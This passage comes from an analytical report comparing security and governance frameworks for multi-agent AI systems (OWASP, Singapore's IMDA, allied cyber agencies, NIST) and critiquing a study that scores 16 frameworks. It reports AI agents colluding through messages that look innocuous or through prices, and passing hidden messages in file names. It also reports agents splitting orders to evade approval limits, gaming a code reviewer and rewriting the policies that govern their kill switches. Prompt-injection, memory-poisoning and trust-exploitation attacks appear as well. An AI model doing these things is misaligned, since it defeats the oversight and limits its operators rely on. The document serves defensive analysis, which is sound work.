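The pattern follows from the threat model security analysts start with, in which they look for a route from an attacker to something worth protecting. In a multi-agent system, most routes run through identities and messages, because an outsider has to pose as an agent, change what it sends or use its permissions. The catalogues cover these points well, and their controls are easy to test. For example, the insurer can send its assessing agent an unsigned message and see whether the agent refuses it.

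Identity checks do not prevent miscoordination. In Reid and colleagues' example, the power-grid agent described a substation as "stable" in a message that was genuine, unaltered and delivered to the right recipient. The message would have passed every identity check, and the second blackout would still have happened.

A security control can give false comfort when agents share the same errors. OWASP's playbook recommends that several agents agree before a high-risk action. This vote is useful against an attacker who controls one of five fraud-detection agents, because the other four can outvote that agent. But if all five share a blind spot, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

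Collusion is difficult for a different reason. Security teams protect the owner of a system, but collusion harms customers, who have no account or server for the team to defend. Even an owner who wanted to catch colluding agents might not be able to. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide their coordination in messages that look normal to someone who reads all of them. Sotiropoulos is a co-author, so at least one of the people who lead OWASP's work knows that the problem goes beyond forged messages.

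Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) noticed the same assumption when they scored 16 frameworks for *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They gave OWASP's agentic project the highest score, and they write that most of the frameworks presuppose "identifiable adversarial inputs". A framework's choice of threats can also affect what researchers test. For *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 4,047 recorded agent sessions around OWASP's categories. They limited it to single agents, and it includes none of the threats T12 to T14. A company could do well on tests of this kind without learning anything about how its agents interact.

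### Security controls as protection against accidents

Security specialists can reply that many of their controls work whatever the cause of a problem. A spending limit, for example, caps what can be spent by either a thief or a confused agent. Two failures at the insurer show how far this is true.

In the first case, a customer's email gives no date for the water damage. The assessing agent returns the claim to the triage agent and asks for the date. The triage agent cannot find one, so it sends the same summary again, and the two agents repeat this all night. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a test that deliberately introduces 15 types of fault into multi-agent systems, including endless message cycles like this one. OWASP recommends quotas to prevent attackers from flooding a system with requests, and a quota of, say, five returns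 per claim would also end this loop. The reply is therefore right about this case, although someone still has to ask the customer for the date.

In the second failure, the triage agent guesses that a policy "appears current" and the assessing agent pays the claim. Authentication confirms only that the triage agent sent the summary, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. A quota has no effect on a single message, and monitoring finds nothing unusual if the agent writes such phrases every day. Requiring three assessing agents to agree does not help if all three see only the summary. Good logs would let an investigator discover the guess, but only after the insurer had paid. The second check that OWASP recommends for T5 would prevent the payment if it involved consulting the policy record, but not if another agent only reread the summary.

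The reply therefore holds when an accident produces the same signs as an attack, such as too many messages or an enormous order. When the accident looks like normal work, the reply holds only if a control compares the message with a source outside the conversation.

Results from MAS-FIRE suggest that the arrangement of the agents also matters. Systems that pass work down a line were very vulnerable to faults, while those in which agents go back over the work were much more resilient, at 79% to 91%. When the fault was blind trust in another agent, GPT-5 reached only 6.3%, against 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5's strict compliance with what it receives. An agent that follows instructions closely may follow another agent's mistake just as closely, and a valid signature on the message will not prevent this. For the insurer's second failure, letting the assessing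 agent check the policy record and question the summary would probably help more than any further protection of the channel.

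## Reading the official guidance written for agents

In 2026, several governments and a university research centre published guidance specifically for agents. This guidance gives accidents more weight than the security catalogues do, and Singapore's framework even covers price collusion between agents that nobody has attacked. But the guidance describes multi-agent risks more fully than the controls for them, and most of the tests it recommends have no pass mark.

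### What is finished and what is only planned

The earliest of these documents was the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in January and revised in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In February, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile that extends the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to agents.

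The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) followed with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two American partners, announced the guidance on 1 May.

In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their limits. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) called these "rogue AI agent incidents", so the practices are very probably what Parnes criticised on 3 December in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026).

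NIST's other work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its January 2026 request for information contains questions about agent security but no controls. The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme for developing standards, which an insurer cannot apply until they exist. NIST also plans control overlays that would adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, with separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems. The multi-agent overlay could become the most directly relevant NIST document, but an assessor should give no credit for a planned control.

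### Which risks the guidance names

In January, IMDA described two risks that arise between agents. One was a cascade, where, for example, an agent invents a stock figure and other agents then order too much or too little. The other was unpredictable outcomes, such as bottlenecks in a factory where the agents managing machines and inventory give one machine too much priority. IMDA then collected feedback from more than 60 companies and added a section on multi-agent risks in version 1.5. The new risks include miscoordination, conflict, collusion and "agent sprawl", in which an organisation creates agents without tracking them centrally. In the example of conflict, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

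IMDA drew on earlier research for this section. It cites Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, and miscoordination, conflict and collusion are the three main categories that Hammond and colleagues use. Their appearance in an official framework is therefore not independent evidence that they matter. However, the section does include an example of collusion that OWASP's entry on rogue agents leaves out, in which pricing agents belonging to different organisations observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to. Agent sprawl is a risk factor rather than a failure, so an assessor should record it separately.

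ASD's ACSC and its partners divide the risks of agents into five categories. Privilege risks come from agents with more access than they need. Design and configuration risks include permissions that a system checks only at start-up. Behaviour risks include agents taking harmful shortcuts to reach their goals. Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why something happened, such as a payment that resulted from a chain of decisions by several agents with separate logs. Most of these risks can affect a single agent, though the agencies often use several agents to illustrate them.

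Structural risks, the remaining category, come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate tasks to each other with little validation. A small flaw in the software that coordinates them causes them to replan repeatedly and hand over ambiguous subtasks, until the traffic strains the system. Some agents partly fail and hallucinate results, which agents further along accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious or misconfigured tool. The tool sends harmful instructions back into the system, which spread because the agents trust each other's messages.

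The first half of this scenario requires no attacker. A security team that started from the malicious tool would miss the ambiguous subtasks and the accepted hallucinations, which could do serious damage even if every tool were safe. The scenario therefore counts as coverage of cascading failure and, to some extent, of miscoordination. But an assessor shouldn't count the whole structural category as multi-agent coverage, because it also includes misleading tool descriptions and stores of sensitive data, which are just as much of a problem for a single agent.

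The Berkeley profile covers collusion and cascading misinformation across multi-agent systems, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026).

Neither IMDA's list nor the agencies' five categories includes shared errors, the multi-agent risk with the best evidence. IMDA's list also omits conformity. The agencies come close to covering conformity when they warn that a compromised agent may exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms", but agents can also talk each other into an error when none is compromised.

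### Agents that exceed their limits without an attacker

Unlike the security catalogues, the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA leave attackers out of their main definition, that of a "control incident". In such an incident, one or more agents take significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator imposed, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. An agent that follows a prompt injection counts as instructed, so the injection would be an ordinary security incident.

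"Rogue" is a confusing search term because its meaning varies between documents. OWASP uses it for compromised or malicious agents, and ASD's ACSC uses it for compromised ones, but in the October practices it refers to incidents that no attacker caused. An assessor who put all three in one row of a coverage table would be combining nearly opposite risks.

Several earlier cases show where the definition applies:

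| Case | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use file names as a hidden message board | Yes, if nobody told them to and it broke the limits on their task |
| A claimant's email contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim, and the insurer's agents obey | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| A stock-ordering agent splits its orders to stay under a $10,000 approval limit | Unclear, because another agent set the limit and the definition concerns limits set by the operator |
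| The insurer's triage agent guesses that a policy "appears current" | Probably not, because the agent stayed within its task |

The last two cases matter most for multi-agent systems. When agents can impose rules on each other, an organisation has to decide which of those rules count as its own. Neither kind of security guidance covers an honest misunderstanding, which involves no attacker and no agent exceeding its limits.

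Two of the technical controls deal directly with communication between agents. Practice 1.2 is to limit it to intended channels, so that agents cannot coordinate without authorisation, and practice 1.4 is to find and restrict other routes that messages could take. Both are necessary because a developer might block direct messages between agents but still let them write files to the same folder, where they could pass messages in the file names. The developer could test for such routes by giving two test agents a reason to communicate, closing the intended channel, and seeing whether one can still get a fact to the other.

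The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. The insurer could use some of the controls, but the agencies did not write them with systems like its two claims agents in mind.

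Parnes objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The practices do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents. However, these steps are voluntary for the organisation whose agents caused the harm, so a company whose systems those agents entered would still depend on that organisation to take them.

### Controls at the handoff

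IMDA's two sample controls for interactions between agents are to make them communicate in a structured format instead of free text and to limit the memory they share. Neither would help against the collusion in IMDA's own example, because those agents exchange no messages, share no memory, and learn everything they need from public prices.

A structured format would help the insurer, but only if the insurer chooses the fields carefully. If the form has a yes-or-no field for "Is the policy current?", the triage agent will turn "appears current" into "yes", and the assessing agent won't see the one word that suggested doubt. A better form would have fields for the policy's expiry date and the record it came from, which the triage agent would leave empty if it had not looked up the date.

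ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of a response came from, and that organisations check critical outputs against multiple sources. They present both mainly as security measures, but the insurer could use them to catch an honest guess. They also recommend strict boundaries and controls at handoffs, a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, and time limits on delegated authority.

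A case study in IMDA's framework shows how a system can check documents without relying on its agents. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built a system of agents that answers security questionnaires using a client's documents. The agents sometimes relied on documents that had expired. The company recorded each document's version and expiry date and used these records to ensure that the agents received only current ones, rather than instructing the agents to be more careful. The insurer could likewise have an ordinary program compare the date of the water damage with the dates on the policy, so that neither agent would need to judge whether the policy was current.

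This also suggests an answer to Stanford Law School's main criticism of the Berkeley profile, that its controls assume away the problem they are supposed to solve. A kill switch, for example, is of little use if the agent can rewrite the policy that governs it. The criticism applies strongly to any control that depends on the agent's cooperation, but much less to a payment limit in the bank's software, which the agent cannot change. IMDA makes the same distinction when it recommends software-enforced limits over prompt instructions, especially for risky actions.

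Two other common recommendations can make multi-agent risks worse. The first is to divide work among specialised agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, and IMDA advises companies that use OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to choose several narrow agents over one with unrestricted access. This limits what a thief can do with one agent's login. But each division creates another handoff, and IMDA also lists several interacting agents as a factor that makes failures more likely. At the insurer, giving the assessing agent read-only access to the policy record would let it check a summary with little loss of security.

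The other recommendation is to have agents check agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a human as well for high stakes. Shared errors weaken this control, as they do OWASP's similar one. If two agents each wrongly approve 10% of bad payments, both would approve 1% if their errors were independent, but about 4.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel (0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9). The control is still worth having, because the second agent prevents more than half of the mistakes the first would let through.

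### Testing the agents together

IMDA recommends testing agents both individually and together, partly to see how one compromised agent affects the others. It advises organisations to test the whole workflow in conditions close to real use, and to repeat the tests because agents do not always respond in the same way. It also expects some miscoordination to appear only after deployment, so it recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring.

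ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest a more specific experiment: testing an agent with and without other agents present. If the assessing agent makes the right decision on its own but the wrong one alongside the triage agent, the insurer has evidence that the interaction caused the failure. They also recommend "multi-agent red teaming or chaos testing". In chaos testing, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds.

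The Berkeley profile applies a similar idea to the "measure" function of the NIST framework. One step, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), is to compare a multi-agent system's performance with that of individual agents. To do this, the insurer would need to estimate how well the pair should perform. Suppose the triage agent summarises 96% of claims correctly, and the assessing agent decides 95% of claims correctly when it has an accurate summary. If every bad summary led to a bad decision, the pair should be right about 91% of the time (0.96 × 0.95).

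If the pair is right on only 84% of 200 test claims, something is probably going wrong between the agents, since chance alone would usually move the result no more than about five percentage points from 91%. The summaries may be accurate by the triage agent's standard but too vague for the assessing agent. A score well above 91% would suggest that the assessing agent is catching some of the triage agent's mistakes.

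Someone has to decide what these tests should cover. For this, ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), because they consider it insufficient to analyse components one at a time. Engineers developed STPA for safety in complex systems. An analyst starts with the losses to avoid, such as paying a claim on a lapsed policy, and draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each action, the analyst asks when taking it, not taking it or taking it at the wrong time would cause harm, and then looks for what could lead to those cases.

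At the insurer, the analyst would find that "pay the claim" is harmful when the policy has lapsed. The diagram would show that the assessing agent gets its information about the policy only from the triage agent. The vague handoff is then an obvious cause to consider, even though the analysis involves no attacker. For accidents between agents, STPA is therefore a better starting point than threat modelling, and perhaps the most useful recommendation in the allied guidance. However, it takes more work than reading a checklist, and it depends on the analyst including both agents in the diagram.

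None of these recommendations specifies what result is good enough. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced in January that guidelines for testing agentic applications were in development. These could fill the gap if they include pass marks, or at least a procedure for setting them.

The next table shows what the provisions of the Singapore framework and the allied guidance contribute on each of the five main risks.

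| Risk | Statement of the risk | Control an organisation can apply | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Neither | None specific, and multi-agent approval is exposed to them | None specific |
| Conformity | Allied guidance, but only when an agent is compromised | None specific | Allied guidance: run with and without other agents |
| Cascading failure | Both | Both: isolate agents; allied guidance: source references and output checks | Both: compromise or break one part and observe the others |
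| Miscoordination | Singapore by name, allied guidance through its scenario | Singapore: structured messages; allied guidance: controls at handoffs | Both: test agents together |
| Collusion | Singapore | None specific | None specific |

The collusion row has a practical explanation. IMDA notes that testing becomes harder when agents interact across organisations, and a shop has no access to its rival's pricing agent. The shop could still test its own agent against simulated rivals, as Fish and colleagues did, but it has little incentive to look for a failure that raises its profit.

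### New framework, profile or overlay

An organisation that already follows an older standard can extend it to cover agents in several ways, some of which take more work than others. Suppose the insurer wants a rule that the assessing agent must see the source of any statement about cover.

A company that adopts a new framework, such as the one from Singapore's IMDA, has to work out where the new rules belong in its existing procedures. It may end up with two risk assessments for the same agents, one under the new framework and one under the old. This is less of a problem for companies that already use the 2020 framework on which IMDA built. The publisher of a new framework, however, can add whatever seems important without fitting it to an existing structure. IMDA took about four months to add its section on multi-agent risks.

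A profile keeps the structure of the older framework and adds guidance within it. An insurer that already uses the NIST framework could put a test of the rule under Measure 2.3, which concerns performance in conditions similar to deployment, and keep the same staff and files. But a profile can inherit the assumptions of the framework it extends. Stanford Law School criticises Berkeley's profile for this, arguing that it still relies on an architecture designed for single models. A profile of the NIST framework also saves little work for an insurer that has organised everything around ISO/IEC 42001.

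An overlay is more specific. It selects controls from a catalogue and adjusts them for a particular use. SP 800-53, for example, already has a control for checking the validity of information that enters a system. A multi-agent overlay could specify that this control applies to messages from other agents, and that a statement about insurance cover is valid only if it cites a source. The insurer's security team would then extend a check it already performs on customers' web forms, and an auditor could test the check by sending a message without a source. An overlay requires the least interpretation from an organisation that already uses the catalogue, but any other organisation would first have to adopt the underlying controls.

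The October practices show roughly how this works, although they are not an overlay. NIST, NSA and CISA link most of the technical controls to entries in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general framework for managing cyber risk. They link the limit on communication between agents to an entry on protecting networks, so a team that already has a file on that entry knows where to record the new control. The advice to give agents clear instructions about the scope of their task has no such link, so a company that only updated its existing files might overlook it.

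ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to manage the security of agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. This makes sense for logins, permissions and messages, which the security team already has the tools and authority to manage. It works poorly for collusion, so an organisation that uses agents to set prices would need to assign that risk to someone outside the security team, such as its competition lawyers.

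## The study that scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats

To compare frameworks on a common measure, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 of them in March 2026 against a single list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Coverage ranged from 65.3% for OWASP's agentic project to 6.2% for a set of US defence guidelines. These percentages are an imperfect measure of how well the frameworks cover multi-agent risks, because many of the threats could also affect an agent working alone and the list has little on failures that happen without an attacker.

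The paper is a response to the questions about agent security that NIST (2026) published in January. NIST accepted comments until 9 March and received more than 80 substantive ones, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Submitting the paper to NIST doesn't mean that NIST agrees with it. Its authors work with Crew Scaler, a non-profit that offers training and advice on adopting AI, and they describe the paper as an initial version of ongoing research.

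### From 86 chapters to 193 items

In the first of four phases, Nguyen and colleagues assembled a technical description of how companies build multi-agent systems. It has 86 chapters in ten parts, on subjects such as planning, memory, deployment and human approval. One part is about NeMo, NVIDIA's software for building agents.

In the second phase, the team prompted a generative AI model to reason like an attacker about each component and connection in that description. They required an explanation of why each threat differed in kind from the known risks of a single AI system without memory. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then checked them for accuracy and scope, and the team revised or removed those that failed.

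In the third phase, planning, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a search string for each candidate threat to find relevant research. They also classified the threats by maturity, from those attackers already use to those that may appear later.

The abstract describes the fourth phase as scoring the frameworks, but the method section describes it as a literature search for each threat, which was still under way at publication. The detailed account of the method therefore leaves out the scoring.

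Each of the 193 scored items is a heading that groups individual threats. For example, "UI/UX Abstraction and Visibility Gaps" contains six threats about approval screens that hide what agents are doing. This grouping probably explains why Crew Scaler's announcement, in TechIntelPro's *Crew Scaler Releases Agentic AI Security Study* (2026), refers to more than 1,000 risk items. The percentages, however, are shares of the 193 headings.

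Nguyen and colleagues sorted the headings into nine categories. The next table gives the best framework in each category and its average score, on a scale from 1 to 3. The last column is calculated from those averages, as explained below.

| Category | Items | Best framework | Its average | Smallest share of items it can have covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 | 52% |
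| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.71 | 35% |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO toolkit and ATLAS | 2.14 | 57% |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 | 58% |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 | 56% |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO toolkit | 1.68 | 35% |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 | 56% |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 | 42% |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 | 56% |

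The categories differ greatly in size. Data leakage counts almost five times as much as injection in a framework's total, only because the list splits it into more threats.

### The 16 frameworks

| Framework | What it is | Items covered |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Five documents, including the threat list and the Top 10 | 65.3% |
| CDAO Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit | Procedures and software for US defence projects | 62.2% |
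| ATFAA-SHIELD | A threat list for agents, with controls | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attacks on AI | 52.8% |
| ENISA framework | Security practices from the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process framework, scored together with a NIST list of attacks | 48.7% |
| Google's approach to secure AI agents | Design principles | 44.0% |
| GAO AI Accountability Framework | Questions for auditors of US federal agencies | 40.9% |
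| Cisco A2A Scanner | Controls for one protocol between agents | 14.5% |
| US Department of Defense Responsible AI Strategy | Policy goals and the offices responsible for them | 14.0% |
| NSA AI Data Security | Ten practices for protecting data | 9.8% |
| DIU Responsible AI Guidelines | Two worksheets from the US Defense Innovation Unit | 6.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues state nine of these percentages. The figures for Cisco, the defence strategy and the NSA are the number of items the study reports as scoring above 1, divided by 193. The other four frameworks are NIST's Generative AI Profile, a US defence guide to managing AI cybersecurity risk, and two guides from national cyber agencies, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) and *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* describes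 the allied guidance on agents as the third in the series that those two guides began. The allied guidance appeared about two months after the study, so it was not scored. The 16 also exclude ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and Singapore's framework.

Some scores in the table cover more than the named framework. The NIST framework's score also reflects a separate NIST document on attacks against machine learning, which Nguyen and colleagues credit with the most direct coverage. An organisation that uses only the framework should not assume that it has 48.7% coverage. OWASP's score is for five documents together, so it doesn't apply to the Top 10 alone.

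The CDAO toolkit, which shares second place, comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It divides an AI project into seven stages with checkpoints between them and includes a database of about 100 tools. During development, a team must guard against prompt injection and poisoned training data. Later, the team must carry out red teaming, prepare for incidents and monitor the system for changes in behaviour. The toolkit often names software for these tasks, which makes it more practical than a statement of principles. But Nguyen and colleagues list gaps in its coverage of agents that manipulate other agents and of malicious instructions that spread like a worm, so it is weak on threats that depend on having several agents.

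ATFAA-SHIELD, by Narajala and Narayan of Amazon Web Services, describes nine threats to agents (ATFAA) and six strategies for dealing with them (SHIELD). The strategies include dividing systems into isolated segments, verifying that records are intact and spreading approval among independent validators. One of the threats is a "belief loop". Suppose an attacker adds a note to the insurer's shared memory that a certain repairer needs no checks. The agents find the note, pay the repairer and record the payment, which then looks like evidence that the note was right. SHIELD's cryptographic checks could reveal that someone had altered the memory, but they would not help if an agent had written the false note by mistake, because nobody would have altered the record afterwards.

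ENISA published its framework in June 2023. One layer covers ordinary IT security, another covers threats to machine learning, and a third gives advice for particular industries. Nguyen and colleagues write that the framework has no guidance on prompt injection or on the exploitation of trust between agents. It still covers half of the threats on their list, largely through access control, supply chain security and logging, which protect multi-agent systems much as they protect other IT systems.

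The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote its framework for auditors in 2021. All 79 of the threats it covers received a score of 2. For example, the framework calls for AI systems to be traceable, and Nguyen and colleagues count this as covering the threat of agents impersonating one another on a dashboard. An auditor could use the requirement to ask how an agency knows which agent did what. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the framework contains no specific technical controls, so an engineer would not learn from it how to prevent the impersonation.

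The Cisco A2A Scanner, by contrast, deals only with the A2A protocol and specifies controls such as signatures on the "agent card" in which an agent describes itself. It is separate from Cisco's catalogue of AI threats. The scanner covers 28 of the 193 threats, about a third as many as GAO's audit questions cover. Scoring by coverage of a long list favors broad frameworks, so a company that connects agents through A2A would be wrong to choose GAO's framework over the scanner because it scored higher.

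### How the scores work

Nguyen and colleagues scored each framework on each item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored 2 or 3.

The average score follows from two shares. Every item contributes one point, every item that scored at least 2 adds another, and every item that scored 3 adds one more:

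average = 1 + share scoring 2 or 3 + share scoring 3

OWASP scored at least 2 on 126 of the 193 items, including 28 on which it scored 3. Its average is 1 + 126/193 + 28/193 ≈ 1.798, which matches the published figure.

Because the scale runs from 1 to 3, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still average 1. Non-determinism, the weakest category, averages 1.231 across the 16 frameworks, about 12% of the way from 1 to 3. With that average, the frameworks covered between 12% and 23% of the category on average, depending on whether every covered threat scored 3 or every one scored 2. For data leakage, which averages 1.340, the range is 17% to 34%.

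Readers also cannot tell from the lowest score, 1, whether a framework mentions a threat briefly or omits it. A 1 is defined as "minimal guidance", but when Nguyen and colleagues discuss items on which every framework scored 1, they say that no framework provides even indirect coverage.

To choose the three "most mature" frameworks, they combined the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with coverage:

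composite = 0.6 × (average − 1) / 2 + 0.4 × coverage

OWASP's score is 0.6 × 0.399 + 0.4 × 0.653 = 0.239 + 0.261 = 0.500. The CDAO toolkit scored 0.449 and ATFAA-SHIELD 0.445.

The composite contains less than it seems to, because the average already depends on coverage. Putting the first formula into the second gives a simpler version:

composite = 0.7 × share scoring 2 or 3 + 0.3 × share scoring 3

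An item with indirect guidance therefore scores 70% as much as one with a specific mitigation. The formula doesn't account for whether anyone has used the framework or tested its controls, so the term "mature" overstates what it measures.

The order changes if only specific mitigations count. OWASP still leads with 28 items, but ATLAS moves up to second with 19. The NIST entry comes next with about 10, because Nguyen and colleagues describe 84 of the 94 items it covers as moderate. The CDAO toolkit has 9 and ATFAA-SHIELD has 6. This ranking is more useful to a team that needs to know what to build, but even OWASP offers specific mitigations for only about one item in seven.

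### A claim that the scores contradict

According to the abstract, "No reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category." This cannot be true, because OWASP covered 65.3% of the whole list and so must have covered more than half of at least one category.

A category's average can be used to work out the minimum number of items that scored above 1. OWASP averaged 2.16 on the 19 identity items, which puts its total 22 points above the minimum score of 1 per item. Each item can add at most two of those points, so at least 11 items (58%) must have scored above 1. The last column of the first table gives this minimum percentage for the best framework in each category, and it is above half in six of the nine.

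Timing and monitoring is a seventh. ENISA's average there implies a total of 10 points above the minimum score across the 12 items. ENISA covered 98 items on the full list and scored 2 on 96 of them, so only two can have scored 3. At least eight of the 12 monitoring items must therefore have scored 2 or 3.

Nguyen and colleagues may instead have been making a claim about the field as a whole, which is more plausible. In a chart of averages across all frameworks, they say that no category reaches 1.6, which they treat as the point where most frameworks give meaningful coverage. But 1.6 is not a strict boundary. Memory poisoning averages 1.578, and its average coverage could be slightly above half if few of its scores were 3s.

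The paper also has smaller errors. Nguyen and colleagues write that OWASP leads five of the nine categories, but their table shows it leading or sharing the lead in four. When they discuss the defence strategy, they refer to 174 threat categories instead of 193. They also call OWASP's project the only reviewed framework built specifically for agentic systems, although they describe both ATFAA-SHIELD and Google's principles as being for agents. None of these errors changes the ranking much, but the paper's figures are worth recalculating before citing them.

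### The weakest categories and the five uncovered items

Non-determinism means that an agent can respond differently to the same input. Passing a test once is therefore only partial evidence of how the insurer's triage agent will behave later, and any variation in its summaries changes what the assessing agent receives. Most of the 16 frameworks assume more predictable software. The CDAO toolkit does best on non-determinism because it requires continuous monitoring, which can reveal a change that earlier tests missed.

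Trust exploitation is the third-weakest category, with an average of 1.369, and there is better evidence that it matters than for most of the other categories. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks through a trusted agent had a success rate of 82.4%, compared with 41.2% for malicious instructions given directly. Some models refused a harmful command from a person but carried it out when it came from another agent.

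On five items, no framework scored above 1. Three of those items concern planning methods. Monte Carlo tree search explores many possible sequences of actions, partly at random, and hierarchical task networks break a goal into smaller tasks. Both can produce different plans from the same starting point, and Monte Carlo tree search can also leak information through its planning state. These gaps may be real, but they are not urgent for most companies, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed avoided open-ended planning.

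The fourth item is the exploitation of efficiency measures and resource limits. The fifth is a catch-all, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks". It seems to refer to a group of threats that Nguyen and colleagues place at the end of the trust category and call "marginally relevant" to it. In one of these threats, a second agent assumes the first agent's output is correct without going back to the original conversation.

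This is almost exactly the failure at the insurer, where the assessing agent accepts that a policy "appears current". It is one of the most common failures between agents, but the study lists it among the leftover items. The score is also doubtful, because OWASP's second check on AI-generated information and its Top 10 entry on messages are both relevant to this failure. Another scorer could reasonably give OWASP a 2, which would leave the study with four uncovered items instead of five.

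### Who reviewed the threats and who scored the frameworks

According to the abstract, domain experts validated the threats, but the method section describes an initial review by one professional. That person was certified by the company whose software accounts for a tenth of the knowledge base's parts. One reviewer can remove obvious mistakes, but there was no second reviewer to catch what the first missed or question borderline decisions.

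Because of the source material chosen, some of the scored items are about particular products. AutoGen, CrewAI and Semantic Kernel, three software kits for building agents, each have one, and the threats in other items come from NVIDIA's deployment software. A general framework can lose points for leaving such products out, even though its publisher has good reason not to discuss a product that may soon change.

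Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 items takes 3,088 scores, but neither the method section nor the analysis states who assigned them, how many scorers there were, or whether a language model took part. There is no figure for how often two scorers agreed, and each point on the scale has only a short definition. This matters because two scorers could judge the same text differently. In the GAO example, one might accept a general duty of traceability as indirect coverage of impersonation, while a stricter one would want to see some mention of agents.

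Large differences, such as the one between OWASP's 126 covered items and the DIU guidelines' 12, should hold despite this uncertainty. The close rankings are much less secure. OWASP leads the CDAO toolkit by six items, and ATLAS, ENISA and the NIST entry are spaced four items apart. If a second scorer lowered seven of OWASP's items from 2 to 1 and changed nothing else, OWASP would lose first place on coverage.

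Nguyen and colleagues state that the threats are plausible attacks, which do not necessarily correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities or real incidents. A model reasoning about a system's design may find threats missing from lists compiled from published risks, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository. But well-documented and invented attacks count equally in this list. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), by contrast, links threats to the evidence in 66 studies and examines how realistic the tests behind them were. It concludes that threat lists need to be accompanied by systematic evaluation.

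### How many of the threats need several agents

Nguyen and colleagues intended to include only threats that differ in kind from those facing a single AI system. But they compared against a system that has no memory and often no tools. An agent working alone also differs from such a system, so a threat can pass their test without involving a second agent.

The prompts made this more likely, because a model that has to explain why a threat is special to multi-agent systems will usually produce some reason. Many entries end with something like the point that agents share a component, so a fault in it affects all of them, which is equally true of websites that share a database.

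The threats below all come from the study. The answers show whether each problem would remain if each agent ran alone, which is the test for interaction risks.

| Threat | Does it need several agents? | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious browser extension captures a keystroke and approves an action by accident | No | Yes |
| Someone forces two services to drop the encryption between them | No, any two programs will do | Yes |
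| A compromised agent tells another that it has already checked an action against policy | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that writes code learns to please its reviewer instead of solving the problem | Yes | No |
| Agents in a group chat settle on a wrong answer because one argues strongly for it | Yes | No |
| Refund requests pass through several specialist agents before one can deal with them | Yes | No |

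The headings do not allow a clean count of how many of the 193 threats involve interaction between agents. "Specification Gaming and Misalignment" contains more than 20 threats, including the group chat and the code reviewer. It also includes poisoned training data for a model that calls tools, which endangers a single agent as much as several. Each framework receives one score for the whole heading, so readers cannot tell which of these threats account for the score.

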